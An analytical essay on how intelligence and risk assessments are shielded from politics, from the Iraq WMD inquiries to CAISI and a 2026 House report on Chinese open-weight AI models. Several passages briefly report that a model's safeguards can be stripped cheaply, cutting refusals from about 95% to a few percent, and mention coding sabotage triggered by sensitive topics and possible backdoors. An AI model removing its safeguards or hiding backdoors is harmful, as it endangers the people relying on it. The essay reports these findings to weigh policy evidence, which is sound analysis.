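The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the agencies had overstated most of their main judgments about Iraq's weapons or lacked the evidence for them. Analysts had also built new assessments on old ones without repeating the doubts attached to them. A presidential commission reached similar conclusions in 2005 and found that the claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American officers could not question before the war.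 In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. The commission also criticised the daily briefings for senior officials, which repeated reports from a few sources so often that the reports seemed to come from many.

Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's experts, who knew most about enrichment, thought they were for rockets. The State Department's analysts agreed with them and also rejected the broader claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The classified estimate recorded these objections, but the public version left out many of the caveats and the names of the agencies that disagreed, so voters and most journalists saw a more confident document than the president did.

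In September 2002, the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the dossier had pushed the evidence to its limits and should not have included the claim without explaining what it referred to. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 inquiry found that officials had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". It also described a secret report about nerve agents in glass containers. Someone noticed that such containers were not normal in chemical weapons but did appear in the film *The Rock*. The Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign spy agency, later concluded that the report's source had been lying.

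The inquiries found little direct evidence of pressure. Analysts told the American commission that nobody had made them change a judgment, and Butler found no deliberate distortion. However, the commission described a working environment that discouraged scepticism, and its terms of reference did not let it examine how politicians had used the intelligence. Paul Pillar, formerly the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that the pressure was subtle. Officials kept asking for more on the same suspicions, so analysts spent their time looking for supporting evidence. Asking analysts whether anyone pressured them would probably not detect this kind of pressure.

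Congress reorganised the agencies in 2004 and required them to set standards for analysis. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to be objective and "independent of political consideration", and to follow these rules, among others:

- describe how good the sources are
- separate what the sources reported from what the analyst assumes
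- express uncertainty, using fixed ranges for words such as "likely"
- consider other explanations
- explain any change from an earlier judgment

Each rule addresses a mistake in the Iraq estimate. An early test came in December 2007, when the agencies reported that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003. The finding was unwelcome to President Bush, whose administration had been warning about Iran's programme, but he published it anyway. One case doesn't prove that the reforms made the agencies willing to report unwelcome findings, since they also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the one over Iraq.

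### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked a 1798 law to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The law covers invasions by foreign governments, so he claimed that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for US intelligence agencies, judged that Venezuela probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed because it believed some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

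The council's memo became public on 5 May through a freedom of information request. The next week Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials told reporters that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. The officials did not release the complaints, so outsiders could not assess them.

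Emails that reporters obtained that month count against this explanation. Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked for the memo to be rewritten so that it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. His defenders said he wanted to add context about migration under President Biden. Kent's stated worry, however, was the memo's political effect, not its accuracy. The dismissals may have had several causes, and an official who had found real bias might have made them at the same time. Nothing in the public record shows that Collins's analysts misread their evidence.

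The standards protected the council's conclusion but not the people who wrote it, and other analysts could see what had happened to them. Directive 203 is an order from the director of national intelligence, so it depends on the goodwill of the official whom analysts may most need protection from. In 2004 Butler had recommended a different safeguard for Britain, which was to make the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that writes Britain's assessments, someone "demonstrably beyond influence", probably in the last job of a career. Such a person has no promotion to lose, though a minister can still choose someone sympathetic.

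### Should different people assess a risk and manage it?

American regulators faced a similar problem with chemicals. In the early 1980s, industry groups accused agencies of exaggerating cancer risks to justify regulation, and environmental groups accused the Reagan administration of playing them down. Congress asked for advice from the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. Its 1983 report, widely known as the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four steps:

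1. Does the substance cause harm?
2. How much harm does each dose cause?
3. How much of it are people exposed to?
4. What is the overall risk, and how uncertain is it?

The committee advised agencies to keep these questions clearly distinct from the decision about what to do. The Red Book rejected the idea of separate institutions for the two tasks, although people often cite it as a case for them. The committee thought that moving assessment to a central body would cut assessors off from the people who needed the answers. Assessors would also still have to make judgment calls, such as whether to assume that a chemical that causes tumours in rats also does so in humans. The committee wanted agencies to settle such choices in general guidelines before assessing any particular chemical. It also wanted them to put each assessment in writing and have outside scientists review it before taking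 a major decision.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, objected that people negotiate the boundary between science and policy, and that an assessment presented as pure science can hide choices about values. A 1996 National Research Council report argued that the affected public should help decide which questions an assessment covers. A 2009 report from the council said that assessors often spent years on estimates that didn't help anyone choose between the available options. It recommended that managers help plan an assessment but be forbidden to influence the results.

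After the mad cow disease scandal, the EU separated risk assessment from political decisions. It set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks, and left decisions to the European Commission and national governments. The authority repeatedly found no scientific reason for national bans on a type of genetically modified maize, but several governments kept them. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that countries could ban such crops for other reasons, including farm policy. Governments could still act on political grounds, but the separation made it harder for them to present a political choice as a safety finding.

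### CAISI's two jobs

The US testing body, CAISI, has duties that can conflict. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quotes the announcement that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI systems secure. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, called its language "somewhat contradictory". According to NIST, CAISI must test foreign models, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

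Congress has separated promotion from oversight before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law gave regulation to a new agency. The Federal Aviation Administration had to promote air travel as well as keep it safe until 1996, when Congress dropped the promotional duty after a fatal crash raised doubts about the agency's priorities. In both cases critics feared that the agency would be too lenient towards the industry it promoted. CAISI has the same reason to be lenient towards American developers, and also a reason to be harsh towards their competitors.

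There is a case for keeping CAISI's evaluation and promotional duties together. CAISI has few powers to compel anyone, so it relies on voluntary agreements with American companies for early access to their models, and a purely critical agency might get less access. Its published results on Chinese models also show no consistent slant. The promotional duty would matter more if CAISI had to publish a serious flaw in an American model or judge a European regulator's complaint about one. Because CAISI has a duty to oppose regulation it considers burdensome, it could not credibly judge such a complaint.

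Another weakness is that the secretary's office controlled when the public learned of a security problem. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, wrote in his Just Security article *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the testers had examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI published its results on R1 in September, with Lutnick's statement attached. The delay suggests indecision more than protectionism, since a department with a purely protectionist motive would have rushed to publish bad news about a Chinese competitor.

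Following the Red Book's advice would not require a new agency. CAISI could publish each assessment under its scientists' names on a fixed date, and the commerce secretary could comment on it the next day in a separate statement. Someone else in the department could lobby foreign governments.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The most detailed public account of the evidence, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), covers roughly the first 20 pages of the report.

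| Finding | Main evidence | Kind of evidence | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models are in wide use and hard to track | Documents from three companies; a 41% share of downloads on the leading model site | Business records, market data | Use, not danger |
| Low cost and good performance drive adoption, and America lacks a competitive alternative | A ranking that put the best American open-weight model tenth | Performance ranking, company accounts | Competition |
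| Much Chinese progress depends on American models and data | The September advisory on distillation; a Forbes report on data sales | Officials' judgments, press report | Developers' conduct |
| Beijing is using open models to make other countries dependent | Chinese policy documents; state funding; new licence terms | Official documents | A state's aims |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss them | Tests of hacking ability, safeguards and code quality | Laboratory tests | Product risk |

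Only the last finding directly concerns whether the models are dangerous to use. The evidence for the first is strong and partly reassuring. Airbnb told the committees that it runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees believe hosting the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Download figures are weaker evidence of use, because one company may download a model many times while another may download it once and serve millions of people.

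The second finding has no bearing on safety, since Qwen would be just as safe if American developers released a better and cheaper open-weight model tomorrow. The finding explains why companies choose Chinese models, which the committees need to know to propose a remedy, but it should not raise anyone's estimate of the harm.

The third finding goes further than its sources. The agencies' advisory is reasonable evidence that distillation took place, but it does not establish that "much" of Chinese developers' progress depends on it, because how much they gained is largely unknown. The committees also cited a Forbes report, which Bot Mutiny says they presented as unconfirmed, that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. Such sales may worry an official who wants to slow China down, but the laboratories are buying the data, not taking it without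 permission.

On the fourth finding, the House Homeland Security Committee quotes the Chinese State Council's aim of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The State Council's statement is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but the researchers' views may not be policy. The American government has similar aims, since it runs a programme to promote AI exports and wants to dominate international standards. Wanting influence is therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, though a state with no independent courts could abuse that influence more easily.

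DoorDash's evidence also suggests that dependence is limited so far. The company had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. A company can also keep using a downloaded model if the developer changes the terms for later versions. Firms that host new models for others are more exposed to such changes. Moonshot's K3 licence already requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year.

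For the fifth finding, the committees cited tests showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions sensitive subjects, along with NIST's and Anthropic's assessments of the hacking ability of Zhipu's model. They also reported that someone could cut that model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. These are the committees' best grounds for concern about harm, but safeguards can also be removed from American open-weight models. The concern that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" applies to any model, and is a reason to develop better tests and limit what models can access.

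The committees also examined Chinese military procurement records. In July a tender for a military cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and another project required models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet. Tenders are better evidence than officials' opinions because the buyer wrote them for its own purposes. They show that the military wants these models, but they don't show that DeepSeek cooperated, because anyone can download the models. The Pentagon used Claude for about two years, and few Americans would accept that as proof that Claude is unsafe for a Chinese hotel to use.

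The chairmen's central argument is an analogy with Huawei and the drone maker DJI, whose products spread because they were cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, which is good evidence that delay can be expensive but not evidence of hidden functions. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI (Remler, 2026), cites "extensive evidence of technical backdoors" in Huawei's products as a preview of what AI models might contain, but Britain's inspectors spent years reading Huawei's code and blamed its flaws on bad engineering.

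### One document for risk and industrial policy

The chairmen's recommendations begin with building an American alternative. They also include barring Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and requiring an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees set out to examine both the models' origins and whether American companies had a good domestic option. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described an earlier bill, from September, that also combined these subjects. It would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

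A legislature may reasonably address security and industrial policy together, since it is responsible for both. But a reader can't tell whether the legislature would have described the risk in the same way if there were no American industry to build. The bill goes further by requiring an agency to publicise only Chinese risks, which would produce a one-sided record even if every warning were true.

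The recommendations can be sorted by whether they would still be justified if the United States and China were not competing. A bill of materials would help the owner of a hospital network whatever country the network's models came from. The public learned that Anysphere had built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model only because an independent developer identified it. An American open-model programme would be justified, if at all, by its economic and strategic benefits. The committees could justify a ban on Chinese models in power stations by citing Beijing's legal power over developers, but they could not honestly justify it by citing jailbreak rates, because American open models may have similar rates.

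The chairmen had also announced a conclusion when they opened the inquiry, saying that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The information they then received about Airbnb concerned customer support. To their credit, they published the reassuring details about American servers and easy replacement. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven. A Chinese state newspaper would probably have carried that criticism whatever the committees found, so the criticism adds nothing to the evidence above.

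Part of the report is a classified annex. Readers should not assume that the secret part is more alarming than the public part, because in the 2002 Iraq estimate the secret version contained the doubts. The annex may hold strong evidence about Zhipu and the Chinese military, or it may hold caveats, so an outsider has no basis for changing her estimate in either direction. The committees could reduce the problem by letting members of both parties who have read the annex state publicly whether anything in it contradicts the published findings.

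### Three proposals from 2026

Remler's *Red Lines*, published in June, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The department would use a standard set of tests and announce in advance which developers it planned to test. It would share any classified results within the government no more than 96 hours after release. His August article proposed common standards for American and foreign models, followed by restrictions. A rival proposal, also in Just Security, would let any model into the American market if it passed the same safety tests, perhaps run by a neutral international agency.

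| Protection | *Red Lines* | *Test, Standardize, Restrict* | *Regulate, Don't Ban* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed before the results | Yes | Yes, through published standards | Yes, though details are open |
| American models must meet the same standard | No, they serve as comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| A deadline that limits political delay | 72 hours | None | None, but no sale before testing |
| Testers from other countries | Allies | Allies | Possibly all, including China |
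| Passing the tests brings market access | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

The 72-hour deadline would have prevented the long delay over R1, but it risks rushed mistakes like those in the Iraq estimate, which was written in three weeks. Three days are enough to run automated jailbreak and hijacking tests, but not to search for a backdoor or check whether a surprising score came from a faulty set-up. A quick report could still be useful if it listed what the testers had not examined and gave a date for a fuller one. The deadline also applies only to Chinese models, so it would produce a steady flow of warnings about one country's products.

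In August, Remler partly answers that objection by calling for standards that cover every model. But one of his proposed measures is ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, which would almost guarantee that American models pass and Chinese ones fail. He also predicts, before anyone has written the standards, that no existing Chinese model would come close to passing. This may prove right for jailbreaks, but none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

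His plan for restrictions also makes the tests less decisive than they seem. He offers the 2024 Kaspersky ban as a model and says the Commerce Department found the risk unacceptable however well the software performed. A developer banned on those grounds could pass every test and remain banned. Such a policy can be defensible, but officials should then give the developer's legal position as the reason, not its test scores.

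Joint testing has a clearer record. The British and American agencies published their assessment of K3 within weeks of its release, and readers could compare their separate estimates for GLM-5.2. Remler argues that standing joint assessments would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. These assessments would help most if each country ran its own tests before seeing the others' results.

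An assessment's credibility also depends on which countries take part. In *Red Lines*, Remler wants a core group of nine allies, including Taiwan, partly because the existing international network of testing bodies includes countries that "hedge between the United States and China". Those countries buy from both sides and have less reason to want either to fail, so their agreement would convince an outsider more than another ally's would. The core group would also plan joint action against Chinese developers, so the same officials would have to agree on both the evidence and the sanctions. That would make it harder to follow the Red Book's advice to keep the two questions separate. Holding separate meetings, and publishing the test results before the one on sanctions, would make this easier and keep the benefit of cooperation.

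None of the three proposals would give the head of the American testing body a fixed term or limit the reasons for dismissal. Congress could do both, and could require that any dismissal be explained in writing to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees. Such a law would make it harder to remove someone the week after an unwelcome report, though a determined president could still appoint a loyalist when the term ended.
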